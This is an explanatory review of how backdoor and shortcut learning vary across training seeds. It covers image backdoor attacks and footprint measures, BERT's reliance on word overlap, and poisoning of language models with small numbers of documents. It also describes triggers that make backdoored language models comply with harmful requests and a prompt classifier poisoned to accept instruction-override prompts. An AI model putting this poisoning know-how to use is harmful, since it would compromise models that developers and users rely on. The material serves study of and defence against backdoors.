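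A WaNet network therefore has to distinguish one faint distortion from others like it, which is probably harder than detecting a patch. That may be why WaNet varied and BadNets did not. The choice of warp is a less likely cause, because when Nguyen and Tran trained eight networks on CIFAR-10, each with a newly drawn warp, the ASR was 99.40 ± 0.21%.

They poisoned 10% of the data, twice as much as Tajalli and colleagues did in their seed test. With less poison, a network may barely learn the warp, and small differences between runs could matter more. However, one WaNet run with 2% poison reached 95.3%, far above the weakest run at 5%, so the poisoning rate doesn't explain everything.

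Another possibility is that the weak runs ended during a temporary dip in attack success. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies networks that several organisations train together, each holding different information about the same cases. One attack's success on these networks fluctuated substantially between epochs as well as between seeds. A temporary dip is less likely to explain the weak WaNet runs, because Tajalli and colleagues cut the size of the training steps to a hundredth of its initial value over 200 epochs, which should leave little fluctuation at the end.

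It would also help to know which pictures the weak networks got right, because the reported figures combine all source classes. An ASR of 63.6% could mean that the warp failed on about a third of the pictures in every source class, or that it failed almost completely on three of the nine classes.

### Six measures of a backdoor's footprint

ASR measures only the network's predictions. Tajalli and colleagues also measured "footprints", differences between clean and backdoored behaviour that someone with access to the network could detect.

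Three of their measures use the activations just before the class scores. The silhouette score (SS) treats clean and poisoned pictures as two groups and is close to 1 when the groups are far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. The discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD) measures how far the trigger shifts the distribution of activations. The class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) compares the poisoned pictures from each source class p with clean pictures of the target class t:

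DBI(t, p) = [ S(t) + S(p) ] / M(t, p),

where S is the average distance of a group's members from the group's centre and M is the distance between the two centres. CDBI is the mean over all source classes. A high CDBI indicates overlap and therefore a small footprint, whereas for the other five measures a high value indicates a large one.

The remaining measures concern channels, the units of a convolutional layer that each respond to one kind of pattern. UCLC is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input, and it needs only the network's weights. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average change in a channel's activations when the trigger is added:

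TAC(j) = mean over x of ‖ a(j, x + trigger) − a(j, x) ‖,

where a(j, x) is the activation map of channel j for picture x. TUP combines the two:

TUP(j) = [ TAC(j) in the backdoored network / TAC(j) in a clean network ] × UCLC(j).

Dividing by the clean network's response corrects for the effect the trigger has even without a backdoor. The team averages TUP over the channels of the last convolutional layer.

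Unlike reliance, TAC records only the size of an internal change, not whether the change favours the target class.

### Small variation and unstable rankings

The table gives the values from the original networks, followed by the results of retraining. It shows the median coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over seeds divided by the mean. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) compares two orderings of the four attacks. It is the share of pairs of attacks in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, and the table averages it over all pairs of seeds or target classes. Swapping two neighbouring attacks reverses one of the six pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.67. Unrelated orderings have an average correlation of 0.

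| Measure | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | BppAttack | Variation over seeds | Rank correlation, seeds | Rank correlation, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 0.507 | 0.473 | 0.382 | 0.500 | 2.9% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| CDBI | 0.574 | 0.738 | 0.641 | 0.640 | 6.0% | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| DSWD | 2.01 | 2.05 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 1.4% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| UCLC | 6.59 | 6.49 | 6.33 | 9.42 | 16.6% | −0.07 | 0.33 |
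| TAC | 3.90 | 3.05 | 10.7 | 8.50 | 16.5% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| TUP | 16.2 | 3.68 | 9.30 | 21.0 | 6.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DSWD varies least over seeds but ranks the attacks inconsistently. TAC ranks them more consistently even though it varies about twelve times as much. A ranking's consistency depends on how large the variation between runs is relative to the distance between the attacks. A variation of 1.4% around a DSWD of 2 is about 0.03, so the difference between two attacks typically varies by about 0.04. BadNets and Blend were only 0.04 apart in the original runs, so another seed can easily reverse their order.

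For UCLC, three attacks had values between 6.33 and 6.59, but retraining typically moved each value by about 1.1. The rank correlation between runs was −0.07, so the order of the attacks in one run does not usefully predict their order in another.

TUP's perfect score is partly due to the choice of attacks, whose original TUP values are so far apart that a 7% change cannot alter their order. DFST, an attack that uses a style filter as its trigger, was not part of the seed test. Its TUP in the original run was 3.70, compared with 3.68 for Blend. If the test had included DFST, it and Blend would probably have changed places in some runs.

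SS and CDBI have an additional source of error. The team calculates both on a two-dimensional map of the activations, which it draws with a partly random method called t-SNE. For the seed test, the team fixed this randomness. When it varied the random start and the main setting of t-SNE on CIFAR-10 networks without retraining them, CDBI changed by 12%, twice the variation from retraining. (The original SS and CDBI values in the table come from maps without a fixed seed, so they are not directly comparable with the retrained ones.)

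### Weaker backdoors leave smaller footprints

TUP varied most across runs for WaNet. It was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two weak runs and 8.9 to 9.6 in the other three. The coefficient of variation was about 23%, more than three times the median over attacks in the table.

The weak runs have smaller footprints because their networks learned a weaker backdoor. The warp alters the pictures as much as in the other runs, and a clean network should respond to it about equally, so a lower TUP mostly reflects a weaker response in the poisoned network. In the run with an ASR of 63.6%, more than a third of the warped pictures did not get the target label. Their activations probably stayed closer to those of their own class, which would also reduce the separation between clean and poisoned pictures.

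A small footprint can therefore mean either that a backdoor is well hidden or that the network has only partly learned it. To tell these apart, Tajalli and colleagues repeated their comparison of the ten attacks without the networks whose ASR was below 60%, and again without those below 80%. For each kind of footprint, the same attack still had the smallest one. But when each combination has only one network, whether it passes the filter can depend on the seed. WaNet's original run, for example, is well above the 80% threshold, while its weakest run is below it.

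### Lower poisoning rates

The seed test covers four attacks, one small dataset, one architecture and one poisoning rate, and at that rate most of the attacks are close to their maximum ASR. The main experiments show how much ASR can vary in other settings. Each cell of the next table gives the ASR at 5% poisoning, then at 0.3%, or at 2% for WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
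|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.8% | 100% → 94.0% | 100% → 86.7% |
| Blend | 99.8% → 94.8% | 99.7% → 88.6% | 99.4% → 84.2% | 98.9% → 73.5% |
| WaNet | 98.5% → 95.3% | 99.8% → 91.7% | 99.9% → 87.9% | 97.2% → 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% → 69.5% | 99.9% → 88.0% | 98.4% → 4.7% | 73.6% → 1.0% |

At the 5% rate, all but one of the sixteen figures are above 97%. At the lower rates, ten are below 90%, and every figure comes from a single run. If the margin model for targeted poisons also applies here, retraining should change the outcome most in these settings. The 3-point drop for WaNet on CIFAR-10 also means little, because changing the seed alone can move its ASR by 36 points.

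The team did retrain one attack, Adap-Patch, at a low poison rate. It is designed to make the activations of triggered pictures resemble those of ordinary ones. Its original run, with 0.3% poison on CIFAR-10, had an ASR of 92.2%. Of 15 runs across three target classes, 13 had an ASR of at least 80%, and the lowest was 71.5%. SS varied tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, but stayed below 0.37, the lowest SS among the 28 networks in the seed test. The conclusion that Adap-Patch has a smaller footprint by this measure therefore held after retraining.

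Other studies suggest that the seed matters more at low poisoning rates. In *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained every configuration five times at poisoning rates of 0.5% to 2%. ASR could change abruptly in this range. For one trigger on a ResNet, it rose from 40% to over 90% when the trigger's width grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width.

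Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured the transition in smaller steps. The classifier was a language model with 1.5 billion weights and an adapter, a small set of extra weights, trained to flag prompts written to override a model's instructions. The trigger, a phrase citing an internet standard, was meant to make the classifier accept such prompts. Lelle added between 15 and 24 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, with three seeds for each number.

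| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

The ASR comes from 60 test prompts, which would give a sampling error of about 6 points at 22 examples, so most of the spread there is real. The sudden fall in spread at 23 examples may not be real, because three runs give only a rough standard deviation. Lelle attributes the spread to which examples received the trigger, but the same seed also set the starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

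An intermediate ASR does not always vary widely between seeds. When Lelle used smaller adapters and 25 poisoned examples, the mean ASR was 52.8%, and the three seeds gave similar results.

Lelle also tested a footprint measure that, like UCLC, needs only the weights. It measures how much the size of the adapter's weights varies between parts of the model. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, it separated all poisoned adapters from clean ones, an AUC of 1.0. In a model with 7 billion weights, the AUC fell to 0.65, and the seed affected the measure more than the number of poisoned examples did.

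Strong backdoors can also be very stable across seeds in other kinds of model. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an ASR of 99.8% or 100% for each of five seeds. But ASR can vary between runs after a defender tries to remove the backdoor. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) repeatedly ran defences against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. For more than half of the defences, the remaining ASR fluctuated strongly between runs, while clean accuracy mostly stayed stable.

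## Text models trained on misleading or poisoned data

Training runs of the same text classifier can differ widely in how much they rely on a shortcut, even when their ordinary test scores are almost identical. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning (further training) BERT 100 times on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. BERT is a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. Every run started with the same BERT weights, and only the starting weights of the added output layer and the order of the training examples changed.

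For each pair of sentences in MNLI, the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". When the first sentence implies the second, the two tend to share many words, so a network can get many of these pairs right by looking for shared words. Word overlap is a spurious feature because two sentences can share every word without one implying the other.

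### The HANS test

To expose such shortcuts, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS. It targets three rules that a network might learn from MNLI:

- Word overlap: a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
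- Constituent: a sentence implies every complete clause or phrase within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

For each rule, HANS includes sentence pairs where the rule gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. The networks only have to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, so guessing would get half the pairs right. The table shows the results for the 100 networks.

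| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary test) | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% | 1 point |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 points |
| HANS, subsequence gives the wrong answer | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 points |
| HANS, constituent gives the wrong answer | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 points |

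Between runs, ordinary accuracy varied by 1.2 points, while accuracy on the misleading word-overlap pairs varied by 50 points. Accuracy on the other two kinds of misleading pairs varied far less, though it was even lower on average.

One likely reason is that accuracy on the other kinds was close to zero in most runs, which left little room for variation. The same pattern appears within each kind. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. When the first sentence was passive, no network got more than 4% right. For constituent pairs in which the clause follows a word such as "unless", accuracy averaged 41% and ranged from 14% to 70%.

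On MNLI itself, two of the 100 networks gave the same answer on 93.1% of the 9,815 test pairs, on average. All 100 were right about 6,526 pairs and wrong about 526. Whether a network was right about the other 28% depended on the training run.

Choosing the run with the best ordinary score would probably not help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* also covers 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the same size of BERT on another task, recognising paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation accuracy were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. A larger version of BERT varied more between runs, with a standard deviation in ordinary accuracy of 2.24 points, compared with 0.80 for the smaller one. Most of the larger model's variation would remain with unlimited test examples (an estimated 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller model).

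McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can reach many solutions that fit the MNLI data equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence for this from the same 100 networks. Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that the networks that did relatively well on the misleading overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate "basins", regions of low training error separated by weights with higher error.

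### Removing the overlap from a sentence pair

HANS accuracy is only an indirect measure of reliance, because a network might fail for reasons other than word overlap. On average, the 100 networks answered "implies" for 96% of the overlap pairs where this was right and for 72% of those where it was wrong. They could distinguish the two to some extent, but these figures don't measure how their answers would change if the overlap were removed and the meaning stayed the same.

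In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI and to write each one as a short program that returns true or false for a given sentence pair. Ten patterns passed statistical tests for an association with a label. For example, the first sentence implied the second in 54% of pairs where more than half the words overlapped, compared with a third of pairs overall. The language model then rewrote pairs to remove a pattern without changing how the two sentences were related, and a second language model checked the result.

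Ravuru and Srivastava used the same rewritten pairs to test BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type with stronger initial training. They fine-tuned each with three seeds, and both models relied on word overlap in every run. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points on average, depending on how they defined overlap, with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points across seeds.

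BERT and RoBERTa differed more in their reliance on patterns for contradictions. BERT relied on three patterns involving negation or words like "always" that had no clear effect on RoBERTa with any seed.

A test of a tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, found no significant reliance in either model, even though this pattern had the strongest statistical association with its label. This is weak evidence, however, because the test used 27 rewritten pairs, and the average change of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the patterns that did show significant reliance.

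The rewriting also adds some uncertainty. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted MNLI rewrites and found that five had slightly changed the relation between the sentences, so some of the fall in probability may be a correct response to a changed meaning. When a pair contained several patterns, the language model removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them.

BERT and RoBERTa relied on overlap to a similar degree, but their results on HANS differed. On the misleading overlap pairs, BERT's accuracy was 9.5 ± 9.8% over the three seeds and RoBERTa's was 80.5 ± 5.5%. RoBERTa's predictions evidently depend partly on shared words but usually follow word order when the two conflict.

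### A repair that worked differently with each seed

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried to reduce the models' reliance on the patterns. One method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer, using data in which the pattern doesn't predict the label. They built this data by taking equal numbers of examples for each combination of label and pattern (present or absent). The table shows the results for the standard version of this method.

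| Model and measure | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 323 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary MNLI accuracy | 51.5% | 72.1% | 79.7% |
| BERT, accuracy on all of HANS | 50.1% | 52.9% | 50.9% |
| BERT, sign flips | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary MNLI accuracy | 87.3% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa, accuracy on all of HANS | 74.7% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| RoBERTa, sign flips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the repair, BERT had an ordinary accuracy of 84.6 ± 0.2% and a HANS accuracy of 52.4 ± 1.7%. The repair damaged BERT by very different amounts across seeds and did not improve its HANS accuracy. RoBERTa's results hardly varied between seeds.

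Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the damage to sign flips. In a sign flip, the coefficient for one of the ten patterns changes sign, so a pattern that used to count for a label now counts against it, or the reverse. If word overlap counts against "implies", for instance, the network will mislabel many ordinary pairs whose correct label is "implies".

BERT's accuracy was lower in runs with more flips, but with three runs, this order would occur by chance one time in six. Flips can't fully explain the loss either, because the run without any flips still lost about five points.

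The standard repair uses an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. This may make the repair sensitive to small differences between runs. Suppose two units carry the same information and the layer needs a total weight of 1 across them. The L1 penalty is 1 however that weight is split, so small differences in the data can determine the split. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights instead. It is 0.5 for an even split and 1 if one unit gets all the weight, so an even split always has the lowest penalty. Ravuru and Srivastava found the L2 version stable on both models and used it for their main experiments, although BERT still lost 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy without becoming more robust.

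The seed controlled both the original fine-tuning and the repair, so the three results for BERT come from three different networks. These networks had nearly the same accuracy before the repair but may have represented the patterns differently. The repair also involves random choices, such as which examples it draws. Repairing a single BERT network with several seeds would show how much of the variation comes from these choices.

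Another repair, product of experts, combines the main network with a small one that is given only the shortcut patterns, which leaves the main network less to gain from learning them. It raised BERT's accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs in HANS from 9.5% to 54.3%, but the standard deviation over seeds also rose, from 9.8 to 18.9 points. The three runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. The method preserved ordinary accuracy, at 83.7 ± 0.3%, so the usual test would not have revealed the differences between runs.

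The margin model for targeted poisons suggests that the repair makes answers vary more between runs because it moves the margins closer to the threshold, where the same amount of variation changes many more answers.

A model can also rely less on misleading patterns without becoming more accurate. Last-layer retraining reduced BERT's response to the patterns by 62% on average, compared with 52% for product of experts, but only product of experts clearly improved accuracy on HANS.

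The last-layer repair worked much better on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of race, religion or sexuality often accompany the label "toxic". Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy in the worst of 16 groups, each a combination of a label and an identity. The L2 version raised this accuracy from 59.0 ± 1.3% to 71.8 ± 1.9% for BERT and from 55.7 ± 0.7% to 72.1 ± 0.3% for RoBERTa. Before the repair, RoBERTa was slightly less accurate than BERT in the worst group, so its advantage on HANS does not extend to every shortcut.

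### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

These classifiers all learned their shortcuts from unpoisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models that they trained from scratch. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on more text.

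The team measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token) ],

where a token is a word or part of a word, N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger corresponded to noticeably degraded text.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data, at least in this range. In the MNIST dilution experiment, by contrast, extra clean digits slightly weakened a backdoor with only 50 poisoned examples.

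Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. Their charts show the average of the three runs and shade the range from lowest to highest. With 500 poisoned documents, these ranges overlapped for all model sizes throughout training. The relationship between poisoned documents and attack success became more consistent as models grew.

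The attack worked in all 24 models trained with 250 poisoned documents. If the attack had the same chance of failing in each model, a failure rate above about 12% would be unlikely. The team did not test any number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, where the outcome would probably depend most on the seed.

Their fine-tuning experiments, which trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, come closer to this transition. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For the smallest set, the team added a third run at 30 to 60 poisoned examples because results there varied more. Similarly, the success rate for Lelle's prompt classifier varied most between seeds at intermediate numbers of poisoned examples.

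The team summarised these results with a fitted curve:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b),

where n is the size of the training set and b the number of poisoned examples. For a given success rate, the product 0.9^b × ln(n/2) has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies the logarithm by about 1.7, which about five more poisoned examples would offset. The curve reaches 80% earlier than the actual runs did, perhaps because the published constants are rounded, so it is more useful for showing the weak effect of n than for predicting a success rate.

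### When the results became noisier

Souly and colleagues tested whether the stage of training matters, using versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, saved at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its original training. They continued training each version on poisoned text with three seeds, again planting a switch to German. When all three versions used the same small learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), they learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned batches.

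The team then repeated the experiment with the learning rates from Pythia's original training, which were larger at earlier stages. The attack still reached a high success rate after about the same number of batches, but the results were noisier for the version from step 35,000. The larger learning rate is the most likely cause of the noise, since the same version had also learned the backdoor at the small learning rate. The comparison is rough because it used only three seeds.

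The order of the data can matter as well. When the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether 20 poisoned examples were enough depended on their position in the training data. The team has no good explanation for this. Changing the seed also reorders the data, but would almost never gather all the poisoned examples at one end, so its effect should be smaller.

Backdoors with the same success rate can also differ in how long they last. The team trained Pythia on three different mixtures of clean and poisoned text, each until the backdoor's success rate was close to 100%, then continued training on clean text. The success rates fell at different speeds, and two of them switched order along the way. With only three cases, the team draws no conclusion about the cause.

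In a separate test, training Pythia to answer in English even when the question was in German reduced the success rate to almost zero. A trigger that works at the end of initial training may therefore stop working after the further training that most language models receive before release.

### Other strings that act like the trigger

A poisoned language model may also respond to phrases that resemble its trigger but were not planted in its training data. Souly and colleagues found that newly poisoned Pythia models sometimes switched to German after such phrases, too. Further training on clean text largely corrected this.

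In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a broader search for triggers in a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored language models. In one group, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The team added candidate strings to such requests, one at a time, and recorded how often the model complied. The candidates were a prepared list of possible triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary.

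The planted trigger had a high success rate in most models. In OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, a one-token trigger had a success rate close to the maximum. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, both the one-token trigger and a trigger based on meaning had success rates in the high nineties. But many other tokens also had high success rates, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the candidates.

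These models come from several developers and differ in size, design and earlier training, so comparing them doesn't show how much the trigger's rank depends on the seed. In another run of Qwen3-4B, the trigger might rank near the top or in the middle again. Measuring the seed's effect would require retraining the same model several times.

The results show that a high attack success rate does not establish that a model relies on one particular string. This is true even if the model rarely complies without the trigger, as was the case for most of the models. If hundreds of unrelated tokens have the same effect as the trigger, fine-tuning has probably weakened refusal in general, and almost any disturbance may be enough to overcome it. Hughes and colleagues also found that the backdoored models were much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's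 refusals.

The interaction measure introduced for language models would not detect this problem, because a random token could produce the same interaction as the planted trigger. A further control is to add unrelated strings to the poisoned model's input and subtract their average effect from the trigger's.

The backdoored models scored about the same on three standard tests as models fine-tuned on clean data. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points across the backdoored models. Without repeated training runs, it is unclear how much of this range comes from the type of backdoor and how much from chance.

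## Auditing tools tested on networks with planted triggers

Interpretability tools are meant to show what a trained network relies on. Some produce heatmaps of the pixels behind a decision, and others generate images that the network assigns to a chosen class. These tools are hard to evaluate on ordinary networks because nobody knows in advance which features the network relies on. Researchers who plant a trigger know one of those features, so they can check whether a tool reveals it.

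This test is valid only if the network relies on the trigger, and ideally the researcher also knows how strongly. If the network doesn't rely on the trigger, a tool is correct to miss it and wrong to highlight it. Poisoning the data does not guarantee that the network will rely on the trigger, as the two weak WaNet runs showed.

### Twelve triggers in one network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve triggers in a single ResNet-50. They started with a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for two more epochs on poisoned data. The triggers were of three kinds, with four of each:

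- Patches are small pictures, such as a smiley, pasted at a random position. The team blurred their edges so that the network would not simply learn to respond to sharp edges.
- Styles change the look of the whole picture, for instance to that of jaguar fur.
- Natural objects, such as a fork, are already in the photograph. The team used an object detector to find these photographs and changed only their labels.

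The team poisoned one in 3,000 images for each patch or style, and one in 1,500 for each natural object. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The team chose the target classes at random.

Half of the patches and styles were meant to work on any picture, and the other half only on pictures of one randomly chosen source class. For every picture poisoned with a restricted trigger, the team also added the trigger to one picture from another class and left the label of that second picture unchanged. Xiang and colleagues had suggested this remedy for triggers that spread to other source classes. The published table has only one success rate per trigger, so it doesn't show how well the restriction worked.

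The team then tested nine tools that make pictures or patches to push the network towards the target class. Some alter pixels directly, while others use an image generator to keep the result recognisable. One tool, SNAFUE, searches a collection of real photographs for patches that affect the network similarly to the artificial ones.

Casper and colleagues tested nine tools by showing people ten pictures per trigger and asking them to pick the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool, and another group saw the pictures from all nine tools. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 49% of the time with the best single tool, and no tool worked for style triggers. People did best with the combined pictures, but the margin was small enough to be due to chance.

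A real audit would be harder because these tools started from the correct target class, and the source class if there was one, and the correct trigger was always among the eight options. The team also notes that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, which may make these triggers easier to find than ordinary faults.

### The secret triggers

The network also had four secret triggers, all natural objects. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to identify them and to improve on the 49% record for the other twelve. A new version of one of the generator-based tools beat that record, but style triggers remained very hard to identify.

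The table lists all 16 triggers. For the first twelve, the last column shows how many people recognised the trigger from pictures made by FEUD, one of the competing tools. These figures come from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme. For the four secret triggers, the column shows how many of the five entries guessed correctly.

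| Trigger | Kind | Source class | Target class | Success rate | Identified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 82% of people |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% | 92% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% | 5% |
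| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% | 27% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% | 5% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any | Cicada | 30.8% | 85% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any | Bucket | 38.7% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% | 88% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 76% |
| Spoon (secret) | Natural object | Any | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 entries |
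| Carrot (secret) | Natural object | Any | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair (secret) | Natural object | Any | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant (secret) | Natural object | Any | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

Two entries identified all four secret triggers, and both compared the backdoored network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations and calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the target class's logit. It repeats the calculation on an ordinary ImageNet network and ranks words by the difference. An auditor who has no clean version of the network can't make this comparison.

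### Were weakly learned triggers harder to find?

In this network, triggers with a low success rate were no harder to find. Over the first twelve triggers, the correlation between success rate and recognition with FEUD was −0.35, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few triggers. Among the secret triggers, the two with the lowest success rates received nine correct guesses out of ten, and the two with the highest received six.

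The kind of trigger mattered much more. Patches and styles had almost the same average success rate (94.8% and 94.0%), but people recognised 59% of the patches and only 12.5% of the styles, the rate expected from guessing. Natural objects had an average success rate of only 37.4%, yet people recognised 63% of them.

The success rates may not accurately measure how strongly the network linked each trigger to its target. A fork in a photograph can be small or half hidden, whereas a pasted patch always covers 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. The network may respond strongly to a large, clear fork, which a tool that generates pictures can produce, even if most forks in photographs have little effect. Testing forks and patches of equal size would help separate the strength of the link from the visibility of the trigger.

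Some tools also returned core features of the target class instead of the trigger. FEUD described the jaguar style as a dog standing in grass, and the target class, vizsla, is a breed of dog. The developers of another entry, Prototype Generation, likewise found that maximising the target's logit tended to hide triggers behind natural features the network had learned more strongly. A trigger may therefore be hard to find in one class and easy in another, even if it shifts both logits equally.

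### Heatmaps tested on 36 networks

The task is easier for heatmaps, also called saliency maps, because the auditor already has a picture that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on patch triggers in two networks and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's position. Their baseline was a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently did better than this baseline. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes.

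Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, compared seven methods on more networks. They planted triggers in 36 ImageNet networks of three designs. Half of the networks had one target class, with a grey square as the trigger. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger. The team drew a box around the region that each heatmap highlighted and measured two things:

- Overlap is the area shared by this box and the trigger, divided by the total area that they cover together.
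- Recovery rate is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly after the original pixels replace those inside the box.

These measures can give very different results. In one VGG16 network, the LIME method had a recovery rate of 100% but an overlap of only 0.18. If the box contained the whole trigger, it was more than five times the trigger's size. Using recovery rate alone favours boxes that are too big, since replacing the whole picture would always remove the trigger.

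The 36 networks differed in how well they had learned their triggers, with success rates from 36% to 100%. In the four networks below 75%, LIME's recovery rate was still between 97% and 100%. However, Lin and colleagues explained only pictures on which the trigger had changed the network's answer. This makes sense for a test of heatmaps, but it means the recovery rates don't cover pictures on which the trigger failed.

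Trigger size had a clearer effect on LIME's recovery rate, which fell from 98% to 60% when the grey square in the corner of VGG16's images grew from 20 to 60 pixels wide. The trigger's success rate, however, rose from 98% to 100%. Each size had its own network, so part of the fall in recovery may come from differences between training runs.

### What makes such a test faithful

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, set out four criteria for a faithful test of heatmaps:

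- The test must not change the network.
- The test pictures must resemble those the network normally receives.
- There must be a known right answer.
- The score must respond to small differences between heatmaps.

Many earlier tests fail one of the first two criteria. Tests that blank out the highlighted pixels give the network unfamiliar pictures, and tests that retrain on such pictures evaluate a different network. Yang and colleagues also object that the test by Lin and colleagues does not ensure that the trigger alone causes the change in the prediction.

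Their own benchmark, BackX, uses faint watermarks and invisible triggers, so that pictures with the trigger stay close to ordinary ones. It replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest with those of the clean picture and measures how much of the trigger's effect is left:

remaining effect = [ f(repaired) − f(clean) ] / [ f(triggered) − f(clean) ],

where f is the target class's logit. Suppose the logit is 2 for the clean picture, 12 with the trigger and 4 after the repair. The remaining effect is then 0.2, so the heatmap found the pixels responsible for 80% of the shift. Unlike recovery rate, this measure detects changes that leave the final answer the same.

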